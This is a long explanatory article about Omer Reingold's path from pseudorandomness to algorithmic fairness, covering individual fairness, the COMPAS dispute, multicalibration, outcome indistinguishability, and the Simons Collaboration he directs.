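# Omer Reingold and the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness

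## From pseudorandomness to a first definition of fairness (to 2016)

Omer Reingold is an Israeli computer scientist who holds the Rajeev Motwani chair in computer science at Stanford University. He became known for his work in complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or randomness a computation needs. Since January 2021 he has directed the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, a group of theorists who study what it could mean for an algorithm to treat people fairly when it helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* page says the aim is to give the subject firm mathematical foundations, as theory did for cryptography. Reingold moved from studying randomness to privacy and then to fairness, and his earlier work explains much about the definitions of fairness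 he later proposed.

### Randomness and the observer

Reingold received his doctorate in 1998 from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where his advisor was the cryptographer Moni Naor. In *Research-Life Stories*, Reingold (2013) recalled nervously asking Naor for a project and getting many open questions. His first paper came from one of them, which was how to build a pseudorandom function that a machine can compute in parallel. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key to produce outputs that no efficient observer can distinguish from coin tosses.

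Pseudorandomness is the study of objects that are not random but look random to any observer with limited computing power. A coin toss shows why the observer matters. Someone who watches the coin go up can only guess how it will land, but someone with a high-speed camera and a fast computer could measure the speed and spin of the same toss and predict the result.

Computational indistinguishability makes the idea exact. Take two sources of data, D0 and D1, and a class of distinguishers, which are tests that take a sample of data and output 0 or 1. The sources are indistinguishable to that class if every test A in it satisfies

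|Pr[A(D0) = 1] − Pr[A(D1) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number, the largest advantage that any allowed test may have. Suppose D0 is a run of fair coin tosses, while in D1 only the opening toss is fair and every later toss is the opposite of the one before it. A test that reads a single toss finds heads half the time under either source, so its advantage is zero. A test that reads two neighbouring tosses and outputs 1 when they differ will output 1 half the time on D0 and every time on D1, an advantage of 1/2. Whether D1 "looks random" therefore has no answer until someone names the tests.

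After his first paper, Reingold turned to derandomization, the attempt to remove randomness from algorithms without using more time or memory. He wrote that as a student he "almost proved" many times that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms with very little memory. None of the proofs worked, but he kept the intuitions, and his best-known result settles an important case of the question.

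Undirected connectivity is the problem of finding whether a route leads from one given point to another in a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. An algorithm that keeps a list of the points it has visited needs memory in proportion to the whole graph. A randomized algorithm can instead move at random along the lines, storing only its current point and the number of steps it has taken. After enough steps, it has almost certainly visited every point it could reach. In a graph of a million points, the name of one point takes only 20 bits. Reingold found an algorithm that makes no random choices and still needs only a fixed multiple of that length, which theorists call logarithmic space. It won him the Grace Murray Hopper Award for 2005.

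His algorithm depends on the zig-zag product, which he had developed with Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson and for which the three won the Gödel Prize in 2009. The product combines a large graph with a small one to make a new graph that has few lines at each point, like the small one, and is almost as well connected as the large one. Reingold's algorithm repeatedly adds a line for every short walk, which improves the connections but increases the number of lines at each point, and then applies the zig-zag product to reduce that number. After enough rounds, a short route joins any two points that were connected in the original graph, so the algorithm can try all the short routes one by one. It uses little memory because it recomputes each line when needed instead of storing the new graph.

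Reingold carried the habit of defining a property by the tests an object must pass from this work, which did not concern fairness, into his later research on fairness. Multicalibration, a fairness definition he helped create after 2016, has that form.

### From privacy to fairness

Reingold worked at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley from 2009 to 2014. When the laboratory closed, he wrote that he had been free there to follow his curiosity across research areas. Cynthia Dwork, an inventor of differential privacy, also worked at Microsoft. In differential privacy, a curator publishes a deliberately noisy version of a database. For any two databases that differ in one person's record, the published versions must have nearly the same probability distribution. Like pseudorandomness, this requires two sources to be hard to tell apart, but here the requirement holds for every observer, however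 powerful.

Reingold discussed the social side of such definitions on *Windows on Theory*, a blog he wrote with colleagues. The law professor Paul Ohm had remarked in a talk that people in policy debates sometimes raised differential privacy to shut down discussion. In *Occupy Database*, Reingold (2012) answered that no mathematical notion can replace social debate. He gave the example of Alice, who lives in a village where a pollutant has harmed everyone. A study of the village will reveal her health risks even if she withdraws her record, because her neighbours' records are so similar to hers. Differential privacy cannot settle whether this is a breach of her privacy or the whole point of the study.

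Reingold proposed that lawyers and policymakers decide which changes to the data Alice could reasonably demand, such as the removal of her own record or of her messages from her friends' accounts. Mathematicians would then turn each answer into a formal definition and work out which studies remain possible under it. One commenter objected that this simplifies too much, since a lot depends on details such as the exact measure of distance. Reingold agreed that the danger was real but did not think it made the framework useless. He ended the post with recent work on classification, which had led him to think that fairness, too, is a social choice.

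He returned to the point that August in *Advanced Studies in Estate Management* (2012), a post about a puzzle in Jewish law. A man dies owing 100, 200 and 300, and leaves an estate of 200. The Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, awards the creditors 50, 75 and 75. This split is neither equal nor proportional, and commentators failed to explain it convincingly for almost two thousand years. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the rule in 1985. Any two creditors split equally the part of their joint share that both claim. The creditors owed 100 and 200, for example, receive 125 between them. The first can claim only 100 of that, so the other 25 goes to the second, and they split the remaining 100 equally.

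Reingold admired the rule because it always gives exactly one answer, but when a reader asked why it should count as just, he admitted that he could not say. He did offer an example in its favour, in which a creditor owed $100,000 by a bankrupt estate recovers $50,000 instead of the $10,000 that proportional division would give. He added that he had devised the example to produce that effect.

### Fairness Through Awareness

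Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Reingold and Richard Zemel set out to begin the formal study of fair classification in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which they presented at a theory conference in 2012. According to the paper's acknowledgments, the work began with a long conversation with the computer scientist Amos Fiat. The paper's running example came from a newspaper report that a bank used a tracking network to decide which credit cards to show to first-time visitors to its website. Such a system could steer members of a minority towards worse offers without anyone mentioning race.

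Hiding the sensitive attribute from the algorithm does not prevent this, because months of browsing history can reveal a person's ethnicity or sexual orientation in many other ways. Hiding it can also do harm. For example, the most talented students in a minority might go into engineering, while those in the majority go into finance. A recruiter who looks for talent among finance students, without knowing who belongs to which group, would then pick the wrong members of the minority.

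Dwork and colleagues then turned to group fairness, the family of definitions that compare averages between a few named groups. They examined statistical parity, which requires each outcome to be equally common inside and outside a protected group. This is easy to satisfy in bad faith. A restaurant that wanted to keep a group away could show its burger advertisement to exactly the right share of that group, but choose vegetarians. Dwork and colleagues described the same trick in hiring, where a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but takes little care to invite the best ones. A firm can even meet the requirement by selecting unqualified people on purpose, and later cite their poor record as a reason to stop selecting from the group.

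They proposed individual fairness instead: people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment. The formal version starts from a distance d(x, y), which measures how different two people are for that task. The algorithm M gives each person a set of probabilities over outcomes, and it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair x and y, where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. When the outcome is yes or no, D can be the plain difference in the chance of a yes. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one of them gets the loan with probability 0.7, the other's chance must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The use of probabilities matters here. A hard cutoff would put two nearly identical people on opposite sides of the line, one with a loan and one without.

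The condition alone is easy to meet, since an algorithm that refuses everybody treats everybody alike. So "Fairness Through Awareness" adds a loss function, which assigns a loss to each treatment of each person. The bank or advertiser supplies this function but does not choose d. The algorithm minimizes the average loss while meeting the condition for every pair of people. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Differential privacy is a special case of the condition, with databases in place of people.

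Dwork and colleagues also proved that the largest departure from statistical parity that individual fairness allows is the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the average distance, measured by d, that one would have to move the members of one group to make them match the other. Suppose d is the difference in a score between 0 and 1, and each member of a minority scores 0.2 below a counterpart in the majority. An algorithm that grants loans with probability equal to the score satisfies the condition for every pair, yet the minority's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower, the largest gap the condition allows.

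Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether one trusts the score, as *Fairness Through Awareness* acknowledges. For groups that are far apart, the paper describes "fair affirmative action", which matches members of the minority to members of the majority at the least total distance and gives each minority member the treatment of their matches. Similar people within a group still receive similar treatment, and parity holds across the groups. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork compared this to Texas's practice of guaranteeing university places to the top students of every high school.

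The proposal's weak point is that it takes the distance d as given. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls the availability of the distance one of the most challenging parts of its framework. It points out that credit scores and admissions formulas already serve as rough distances, and suggests asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of people and computing the rest. However the distance is chosen, the paper says, it should be public and open to dispute. Five years later Dwork was, if anything, less hopeful. She told Quanta Magazine that this was a much harder problem than privacy, that she doubted people could agree on who should be treated like whom, and that she had no idea how to get a good answer out of machine learning. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey that calls the definition the most famous notion of individual fairness, also objects that a policymaker has to write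 the distance down, which is not simple.

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), Reingold, Michael Kim and Guy Rothblum observed that the right distance may depend on facts missing from the data, in which case it could look arbitrarily complicated in the data the algorithm has. They added that no sample of judgments about pairs can guarantee the condition for every pair. The definition captures something that group averages miss, but in 2012 nobody could say where the distance it requires would come from.

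### COMPAS and the trouble with averages

Group definitions needed no such ingredient, and the public controversy over algorithmic fairness in 2016 was about groups. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that some American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. It reported that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled likely reoffenders. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) recounts that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at equal rates, which it considered the better measure of bias.

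Both sides relied on a recognised definition of fairness. A predictor is an algorithm that gives each individual x a number p(x) between 0 and 1, read as the probability of an outcome. It is calibrated if, among the people who receive the score v, a fraction of about v have the outcome. Northpointe's defence was in effect that COMPAS scores meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica compared error rates, meaning how often people who would not reoffend got a high score and how often people who would reoffend got a low one.

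Both can be right. In a made-up example, a predictor gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and is exactly calibrated in each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 (of whom reoffend) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| People with score 0.2 (of whom reoffend) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Overall rate of reoffending | 50% | 32% |
| Non-reoffenders who got the high score | 20% | 6% |
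| Reoffenders who got the low score | 20% | 50% |

A score of 0.8 means the same in either group, but a harmless member of group A is more than three times as likely to get it as a harmless member of group B.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that this conflict is close to unavoidable. Let μ be the share of a group that reoffends, a the average score of its reoffenders, and b the average score of everyone else. If the predictor is calibrated, the average score in the group is μ, so μa + (1 − μ)b = μ, and therefore b = (1 − a) · μ/(1 − μ). For scores, equal error rates mean that a and b are the same in both groups. If μ differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when a = 1 and b = 0, meaning the predictor is never wrong. Real predictors make errors, and the groups in the COMPAS data had different re-arrest rates.

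The theorem does not determine which property to give up. The law professor Deborah Hellman holds that people must make that choice on normative grounds, a view that *Algorithmic Fairness* endorses and that fits what Reingold had been writing about social choice since 2012. Neither property measures the quality of the data. Pitassi's lecture slides at the University of Toronto mention that predictive policing sends more officers to high-crime areas and that detention affects whether a defendant pleads guilty, so the recorded outcomes partly reflect earlier decisions.

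Reingold found the impossibility result encouraging. In the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021), he said that theoreticians love impossibilities because such results can push them to be more creative. He was much less enthusiastic about group fairness itself, which he called the most commonly used family of definitions but also the weakest, because the people in a group are not all alike. He and his co-authors had given the same reason a decade earlier.

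After the Microsoft laboratory closed, he spent a period at Samsung Research, and by the end of 2016 he had moved to Stanford. In The Stanford Daily's *Fresh Faculty* (2016) he described his graduate work in cryptography and derandomization and his recent interest in privacy and discrimination. He said that the more algorithms affect people's lives, the more their makers have to deal with the ethics. He wanted legal experts, policymakers and sociologists involved, and modestly described computer scientists as contributing a wider range of solutions. He gave the example of a person who clicks on an advertisement as a case where nobody yet knew how to define privacy, and asked what the seller learns about her from the click.

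## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability (2017 to 2021)

Northpointe defended COMPAS by saying that its scores were calibrated for Black defendants and for white defendants. A predictor can be calibrated on two large groups and still treat people within each group unfairly. Reingold's next definition used limits on computation to rule out much of this unfairness. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires a predictor to be calibrated on every sufficiently large subgroup in a chosen family C, which can contain millions of overlapping subgroups, most of them not mentioned in any law.

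Suppose a bank gives each of 100 borrowers a score of 0.6. Half are reliable and repay with probability 0.9, while the other half repay with probability 0.3. On average 60 of the 100 repay, so the score is calibrated on the group. But it is 0.3 too low for each reliable borrower and 0.3 too high for everyone else, and a bank that lends only above 0.7 would reject all 100, including the reliable half. In the lecture slides *Algorithmic Fairness & Loss Minimization*, Reingold called this "algorithmic stereotyping". It can happen without malice, because a profit-seeking lender may put its effort into predicting repayment in richer groups and give everyone in a poor community the same low score.

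### Which subgroups count

A learning algorithm can't be expected to be calibrated on every possible subgroup, because one of those subgroups is the people who will turn out to repay, and nobody can identify them in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagined an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then presents a set of people who did better than their scores. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. To decide which, the researchers proposed asking whether a computation of limited size could have identified the set from the data available at the time. The collection C might contain every subgroup that a combination of four attributes can describe, or every subgroup that a small decision tree can identify. Including more subgroups in C gives stronger protection.

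Let p*(x) be the true probability that borrower x repays, and α a small tolerance. A predictor p is α-calibrated on a subgroup S if, for every score v,

|v − average of p*(x) over the people in S with p(x) = v| ≤ α

where the definition allows arbitrary scores for a fraction α of S. The predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if this holds for every S in C. If C contains the reliable half, the flat score of 0.6 fails for any α below 0.3.

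Multicalibration also goes some way towards individual fairness, without needing the measure of distance between people that nobody knew how to supply. A natural distance between two borrowers is the difference between their true probabilities. Multicalibration only requires predictions to be right on average within many small groups, so nobody has to know those probabilities.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a weather forecast to explain why they strengthened calibration instead of equalizing error rates, the remedy ProPublica's criticism would suggest. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast could hardly have been better, yet the dry days in A had been given an 80% chance of rain and those in B only 20%. The mayor of A may complain that her city's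 dry days were just as sunny as B's, but nobody could have told them from the rainy days beforehand, so unequal error rates alone do not prove discrimination.

### Search and correct

The algorithm can start from any predictor, including one that gives everybody the same score. It then works in a loop:

1. Search C for a subgroup S and a score v where the people in S with score v repay at a rate more than α away from v.
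2. Add the difference to the scores of exactly those people, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
3. Search again with the new scores, and stop when no such subgroup and score remain.

With the 100 borrowers, two corrections are enough.

| | Score, reliable half | Score, other half | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| After adding 0.3 to the reliable half | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
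| After subtracting 0.3 from the other half | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

The loop must end because every correction lowers the squared error. If a correction moves n people, and their true probabilities exceed their scores by δ on average, then

Σ(p* − p − δ)² = Σ(p* − p)² − nδ²

so the total falls by nδ², which is 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 at each step in the table. A correction to one subgroup may spoil the scores of another that overlaps it, but the total still goes down, and it cannot go below zero. If each subgroup holds at least a fraction γ of the population, the number of corrections is at most of the order of 1/(α⁴γ), however many subgroups C contains. It follows that a fairly simple multicalibrated predictor always exists, even when the true probabilities are hopelessly complicated. A simpler version of the loop, which corrects only the average score of each subgroup, restates a 2009 proof about pseudorandom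 distributions.

Nobody observes p*, so the algorithm has to estimate repayment rates from a sample of borrowers whose outcomes are known. Each correction changes which people share a score, so an algorithm that repeatedly uses the same sample may begin to fit chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used differential privacy to prevent this. If no single borrower's record has much effect on the predictor, what holds in the sample also nearly holds for people outside it.

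The sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, for example, fixing four of them gives about 63 million subgroups, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 18. The main difficulty is running time, since a plain search has to go through all 63 million.

A faster search would have to solve a problem called weak agnostic learning. The learner receives people with numerical labels and a guarantee that some rule in C correlates with the labels, and must find a rule that correlates with them at least a little. The problem is "agnostic" because no rule in C has to explain the labels well. In the lending example, each borrower's label is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score. At a score of 0.6, the label is 0.4 for someone who repays and −0.6 for someone who defaults. The labels average zero over all 100 borrowers but 0.3 over the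 reliable half, so a rule that correlates with the labels shows which scores to correct.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that any method for multicalibration on C can be turned into a weak agnostic learner for C. Agnostic learning is hard in general, so no fast method will work for every C. Under cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows at least as some fixed power of the number of subgroups. A good learner can still make the search fast for families with a convenient structure.

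The correction reduces accuracy very little, if at all. It raises an existing predictor's average squared error by less than 6α, and if it changes the scores a lot, it improves them. Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu independently proposed protecting rich families of subgroups at the same time, but they asked for equal error rates or equal selection rates across them, which can conflict with accuracy.

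### Simulated outcomes

A predictor can also serve as a simulator. For each borrower x, toss a coin that comes up "repaid" with probability p(x). Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, required that these simulated outcomes look like the real ones. The other members of the team were Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona. Write y for the real outcome and ỹ for the simulated one. For every distinguisher A in an allowed class,

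|Pr[A(x, p(x), y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, p(x), ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε

This is computational indistinguishability, with real outcomes as one source and the predictor's outcomes as the other.

With the bank's original score of 0.6 for everyone, a test that outputs 1 whenever a borrower repays does so with probability 0.6 on both real and simulated data, so it has no advantage. A test that outputs 1 only when the borrower is in the reliable half and repays does so with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on real data and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on simulated data, an advantage of 0.15. Dividing this by the subgroup's share of the population, one half, gives the calibration error of 0.3. After the two corrections, both probabilities are 0.45.

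Dwork and colleagues proved that this correspondence is general. Any family of subgroups has a closely related class of tests, of similar complexity, such that passing the tests guarantees multicalibration, and the reverse also holds. Reingold remarked that statisticians find multicalibration easier to relate to, while cryptographers prefer indistinguishability. Multicalibration is the more natural starting point for algorithms, and indistinguishability is easier to vary because one can give the tests more or less information.

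### What an individual probability means

A 70% chance of surviving five years is hard to interpret for a particular patient, because the outcome happens only once. If a hospital records only a few facts about each patient, the number could be the survival rate among patients of the same type. But if it records whole genomes, each type has only one patient. Nature may also be deterministic, with every true probability 0 or 1, and observed outcomes cannot rule this out.

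Reingold's answer is to accept a score if no allowed test can refute it from the outcomes, given the information and computing power available, whether or not it equals a true probability. Suppose half of the population is certain to have a heart attack and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient test can tell who is in which half. A score of 1/2 for everyone would then be wrong about every person, but no efficient test could refute it. His slides credit Avi Wigderson with the phrase for this idea, that randomness is in the eye of the beholder.

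The answer stays within what the data can show, but it offers little comfort to the person scored. If the bank's records contain nothing that separates the reliable half from the rest, predicting 0.6 for all 100 borrowers passes every test. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that their method can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would find. Their remedy is to collect better data, which must be relevant to the outcome, since a genome may identify a person uniquely and still reveal nothing about loan repayment. The same algorithm can then continue from the old predictor with the new facts and new tests.

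### What auditors should see

The tests described so far take as input a person, an outcome and usually a score. Dwork and colleagues defined four levels of access to the predictor, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. In the table, s is the size of the largest test and q is the number of queries a test may make to the predictor.

| Access | What the board can use | Size of predictor that suffices |
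|---|---|---|
| None | Patients' files and outcomes | about s/ε² |
| Sample | The same, with the score of each patient | about s/ε² |
| Oracle | Also the score of any other patient the board asks about | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The full program | doubly exponential in 1/ε² (for tests of polynomial size) |

A test that sees the predictor's scores can detect errors that a test without them would miss. Suppose every borrower repays with probability 1/2, and a predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, in a pattern that no allowed test can detect from their files. Without the scores, a test can't distinguish the simulated outcomes from real ones. With them, it can count how often borrowers with a score of 1 repay, which is always in the simulation but half the time in reality. Sample access, where tests see the scores, corresponds to multicalibration. No access corresponds to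 multi-accuracy, a weaker property that concerns only the average score in each subgroup.

With oracle access, the predictor may have to be 10¹⁰⁰ times the size of the tests for ε = 0.1 and q = 10, ignoring constants, compared with 100 times for sample access. The construction is still a loop of searching and correcting, but each new predictor has to contain several copies of the previous one to answer the tests' queries.

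Dwork and colleagues gave evidence that some such jump is unavoidable. In their construction the "individuals" are graphs, and each outcome is a yes or no derived from the number of cliques of a certain size. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. To count the cliques of size 4, one can count the triangles (cliques of size 3) among each point's neighbours, add up the results and divide by 4, because each clique is counted once for each of its points. A test can therefore check the predictor's answers for size 4 against its answers for size 3, and so on for larger sizes. Each test is quick, but a predictor that passes them all must count the largest cliques correctly for most graphs, which seems to take very long.

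From this they drew the political conclusion that people who audit the risk scores courts use should be able to query the program itself, because a record of past predictions permits only much weaker tests with the same computing power. The theorem supports this in principle, since it proves that the gap can be enormous for specially built graphs, but it gives little indication of how much an auditor of a bail algorithm would gain.

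It also rests on an unproved assumption, that counting cliques of size k among n points takes time n^Ω(k), so that the exponent grows in proportion to k. Dwork and colleagues cited several reasons to believe it, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, and the version of that hypothesis for counting solutions. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that also counts solutions, so the counting version is false too, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

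The clique assumption has lost that support but has not been disproved. Fortnow listed the difficulty of finding k-cliques among the results researchers had derived from the hypothesis, and noted that these results could still be true even though the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm does not carry over to every problem of this kind. In December he wrote, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a large clique than trying all the groups.

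Another cited reason was the k-SUM conjecture, which concerns finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero. Anthropic refuted the three-number case in October 2026, though it only reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. J. Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up the result in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), and Computational Complexity reported it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The assumption now depends more on the long failure to find better clique algorithms.

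*Outcome Indistinguishability* also proves a separate lower bound that relies only on the assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory. The events of October do not affect this bound, but it applies only to tests with a very small advantage and to outcomes that no fast process could generate. The case for query access therefore still holds, but with narrower support than it had in 2020.

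### Clalit

The first large use was at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Noam Barda and Noa Dagan of its research institute worked with Rothblum, Yona and others to recalibrate models of cardiovascular and fracture risk for subgroups defined by several traits at once. One subgroup in Reingold's slides is white women in their fifties with low socioeconomic status and a history of immigration. A model that is well calibrated overall can still give doctors misleading risk estimates for such patients.

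In 2020 Clalit needed to know which of its members were most at risk from COVID-19, but had too few cases to train a model. It took an existing predictor of complications from respiratory illness and adjusted the scores to fit group statistics from China. This was possible because the correction step uses only the rate in each subgroup. A bank that learned from elsewhere that 90% of reliable borrowers repay could make the first correction in the example without seeing any repayment records. Like Clalit, it would have to trust that a rate from elsewhere applied to its own customers. Reingold called the result "quite successful" in retrospect, and found the speed of the move from theory to practice exciting and scary.

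### Accuracy and justice

Multicalibration measures predictions against recorded outcomes, and these, like arrest records, may partly reflect earlier decisions. A predictor of arrests can be calibrated on every subgroup and still reproduce any injustice in the policing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raised several such problems. A bank may have lent to so few members of a minority that it cannot learn which of them are likely to repay, or the only attribute in its data may be membership of the minority. Even with perfect data, members may be less likely to repay because past discrimination has lowered their salaries. In that case, supporters of equal error rates can argue that their rule deliberately departs from the true probabilities.

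Reingold and his co-authors replied that they were targeting only discrimination that enters while an algorithm learns and that the data do not support. For some decisions that is the right target. The genetic disease Tay-Sachs is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a testing company would not help them by lowering their predicted risk for the sake of equality. It should not predict from ancestry alone either, and multicalibration requires it to look for differences within each population. Reingold gave a similar example from the care of the elderly, where doctors sometimes miss a disease because they mistake its symptoms for ordinary ageing. But sometimes the symptoms are ordinary ageing, and a blanket correction would lead to unnecessary treatment.

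Most of the objection remains after this reply, because someone still has to judge whether the recorded outcomes should be the standard. Reingold suggested that multicalibration can help there too, as a more refined basis for affirmative action and as a criterion for rejecting the data. A bank that knew which members of a disadvantaged group were likely to repay could direct its help more precisely than one that gave them all the same score, but the scores cannot determine how much help they are owed.

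## Founding the collaboration and the case for theory (2020 to 2023)

Multicalibration judges predictions against recorded outcomes, so it offers little help when the records are faulty. In June 2020, the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds research in mathematics and basic science, announced a collaboration on the theory of algorithmic fairness, directed by Reingold. The announcement, *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists faulty data among the problems on the agenda, along with people who try to game an algorithm, decisions with more than two outcomes, conditions that change over time, and systems that combine several "fair" components.

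The collaboration began work in January 2021. According to the Simons Foundation, its 13 principal investigators received a total of $2 million a year for four years, extendable to seven. Members include Dwork, Kleinberg, Rothblum, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Constantinos Daskalakis of MIT. The Sloan Foundation (2020) gave Dwork a separate grant of $995,133 for a theory of scoring that draws on pseudorandomness and multicalibration. The collaboration has continued past its first four years, since the Simons Foundation's *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* page lists an annual meeting for February 2027.

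The members work at different institutions on their own projects. They hold a weekly research seminar, the principal investigators meet monthly, and a larger group gathers each February. The investigators send regular status reports to the foundation, which said it would judge success by published papers and by the growth of the research community. It wanted more students and postdocs in theoretical computer science to study fairness, and closer partnerships among the people who already did. Neither criterion measures whether actual decisions, such as those about loans, become fairer. Roth said the long-term aim is to inform real systems, but that rigorous foundations have to come first.

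### The case for theory

Reingold opens his slides on fairness with a series of claims under the heading "We hold these truths to be self-evident". Algorithms make or inform decisions everywhere, from bail to dating. They are not objective, because people design them and they learn from historical data, so the worry about discrimination is real. Dealing with it takes philosophers, lawyers, economists and activists, as well as computer scientists, who have a moral obligation to contribute because they are part of the problem. The final claim is that theory has an important role to play.

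That last claim is the least obvious, because a duty to help repair a harm doesn't imply that theorems would help. Computer scientists could also meet the duty by collecting better data or refusing to build some systems. In *Making Algorithms Fair*, the theorist Lipton (2021) called it an embarrassment that his field had not studied fairness earlier, and admitted that he had cared only about making algorithms run faster and use less memory. His regret is a reason to do something about fairness, but it is not evidence for any particular approach.

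Reingold argued for formal definitions of fairness in *Formalizing Fairness*, a 2022 news article in Communications of the ACM. Without an agreed definition, a company can call its software fair without committing itself to anything. A definition lets researchers prove whether an algorithm satisfies it, and they can then explain it in plain English for users and policymakers to debate. "If you don't have definitions, you don't have anything," he said. The COMPAS dispute supports his argument, since the two sides judged bias by different standards. Kleinberg told the Simons Foundation that his impossibility theorem had since appeared in policy briefs and legislative testimony.

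Under a precise definition of fairness, an algorithm can count as fairer even though it is worse for everyone. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who was not a member of the collaboration, gave Communications of the ACM the example of a health care provider choosing between two algorithms. One is 40% accurate for both Black and white patients. The other is 80% accurate for white patients and 60% accurate for Black patients. If fairness means equal accuracy, the first is fairer. Pierson called the choice a value judgment, but the second is more accurate for both groups, and patients in either group would probably prefer it. She also noted that the impossibility results apply to human judges and doctors as much as to software, so the useful comparison is with the decisions people would otherwise make.

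Reingold does not expect the field to settle on a single definition of fairness. He compares "fair" with "secret", a word for which cryptographers have many formal definitions. Suppose a general sends an encrypted yes or no every morning, using a cipher that always turns the same word into the same string. An eavesdropper can't read the string but can see whether today's answer is the same as yesterday's. Whether the messages are secret depends on the definition.

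One researcher listed 21 definitions of fairness in a 2018 tutorial. Reingold told the Simons Foundation that more had appeared since and that all were needed, but he complained that they stood in isolation. He wanted to group them into families, so that an insight about one kind of fairness could help with another. Roth gave a practical reason for doing this. If a bank's software itself decides whether to raise a borrower's credit limit, the bank may want a definition that stops the harm of wrongful refusals from falling mainly on one group, but another kind of definition may suit it better if the software only informs a person who then decides.

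Reingold gave a broader reason for his confidence in theory in *Through the Lens of a Passionate Theoretician*, an essay about a book by Wigderson that appeared in Communications of the ACM in 2020, three months before the foundation's announcement. Wigderson counts as computation any process that changes its surroundings through a sequence of simple, local steps, including those in ant colonies and markets as well as laptops. Reingold argued that this view is useful because resources are limited. An economist may prove that a market has an equilibrium, but predicting that the market will reach it also requires showing that the market could compute it efficiently. The essay mentions fairness only once, where Reingold wrote that such limits change how we understand knowledge, secrecy, fairness and much else. Multicalibration supports this claim about fairness, because the subgroups it protects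 are the ones a limited computation can find.

Theory can also uncover effects that intuition misses. Ligett and her co-authors studied high schools that use grades to get their students into college. If a school gives everyone an A, the grade means nothing, so a strategic school gives only as many as it can while an A still helps a student get in. They found that a slightly noisy standardized test can help colleges make more accurate decisions. In some versions of the model, though, it can also widen the gap between schools that are good at this strategy and schools that are not, a gap the test might be expected to narrow.

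Kleinberg and his collaborators modelled an admissions system designed only to maximise average college performance across generations. It favoured applicants from poorer families because their degrees raised the family's position and improved their children's later performance. No real society has a single decision-maker like this, though a government could use scholarships to similar effect. Both results are good evidence that mathematical models are useful, but they are weaker evidence for Reingold's view that definitions come first, because neither needed a new definition of fairness.

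### The comparison with cryptography

Reingold told the foundation that the field felt "a little bit like cryptography in the '80s". Cryptographers had done a lot of good work by then but still lacked many basic definitions, and within a decade they found definitions that now look trivial. He hoped the collaboration would do the same for fairness.

In cryptography, the sender and receiver of a message want the same thing, and nobody else, including an eavesdropper, has to agree to it. Fairness lacks this advantage. A bank, the applicants it accepts and the applicants it refuses want different things, and all have claims that deserve consideration. What counts as fair also depends on the setting. Dwork has remarked that discriminating makes perfect sense in advertisements for hair products but is completely illegal in advertisements for financial products.

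Ligett also contrasted fairness with privacy in Communications of the ACM. Privacy can be defined absolutely, so a patient can know how much privacy a hospital gives her without asking what it does with anyone else's data. Fairness is usually relative, and an applicant who is refused a loan often cannot tell whether the refusal was unfair until she learns who got one.

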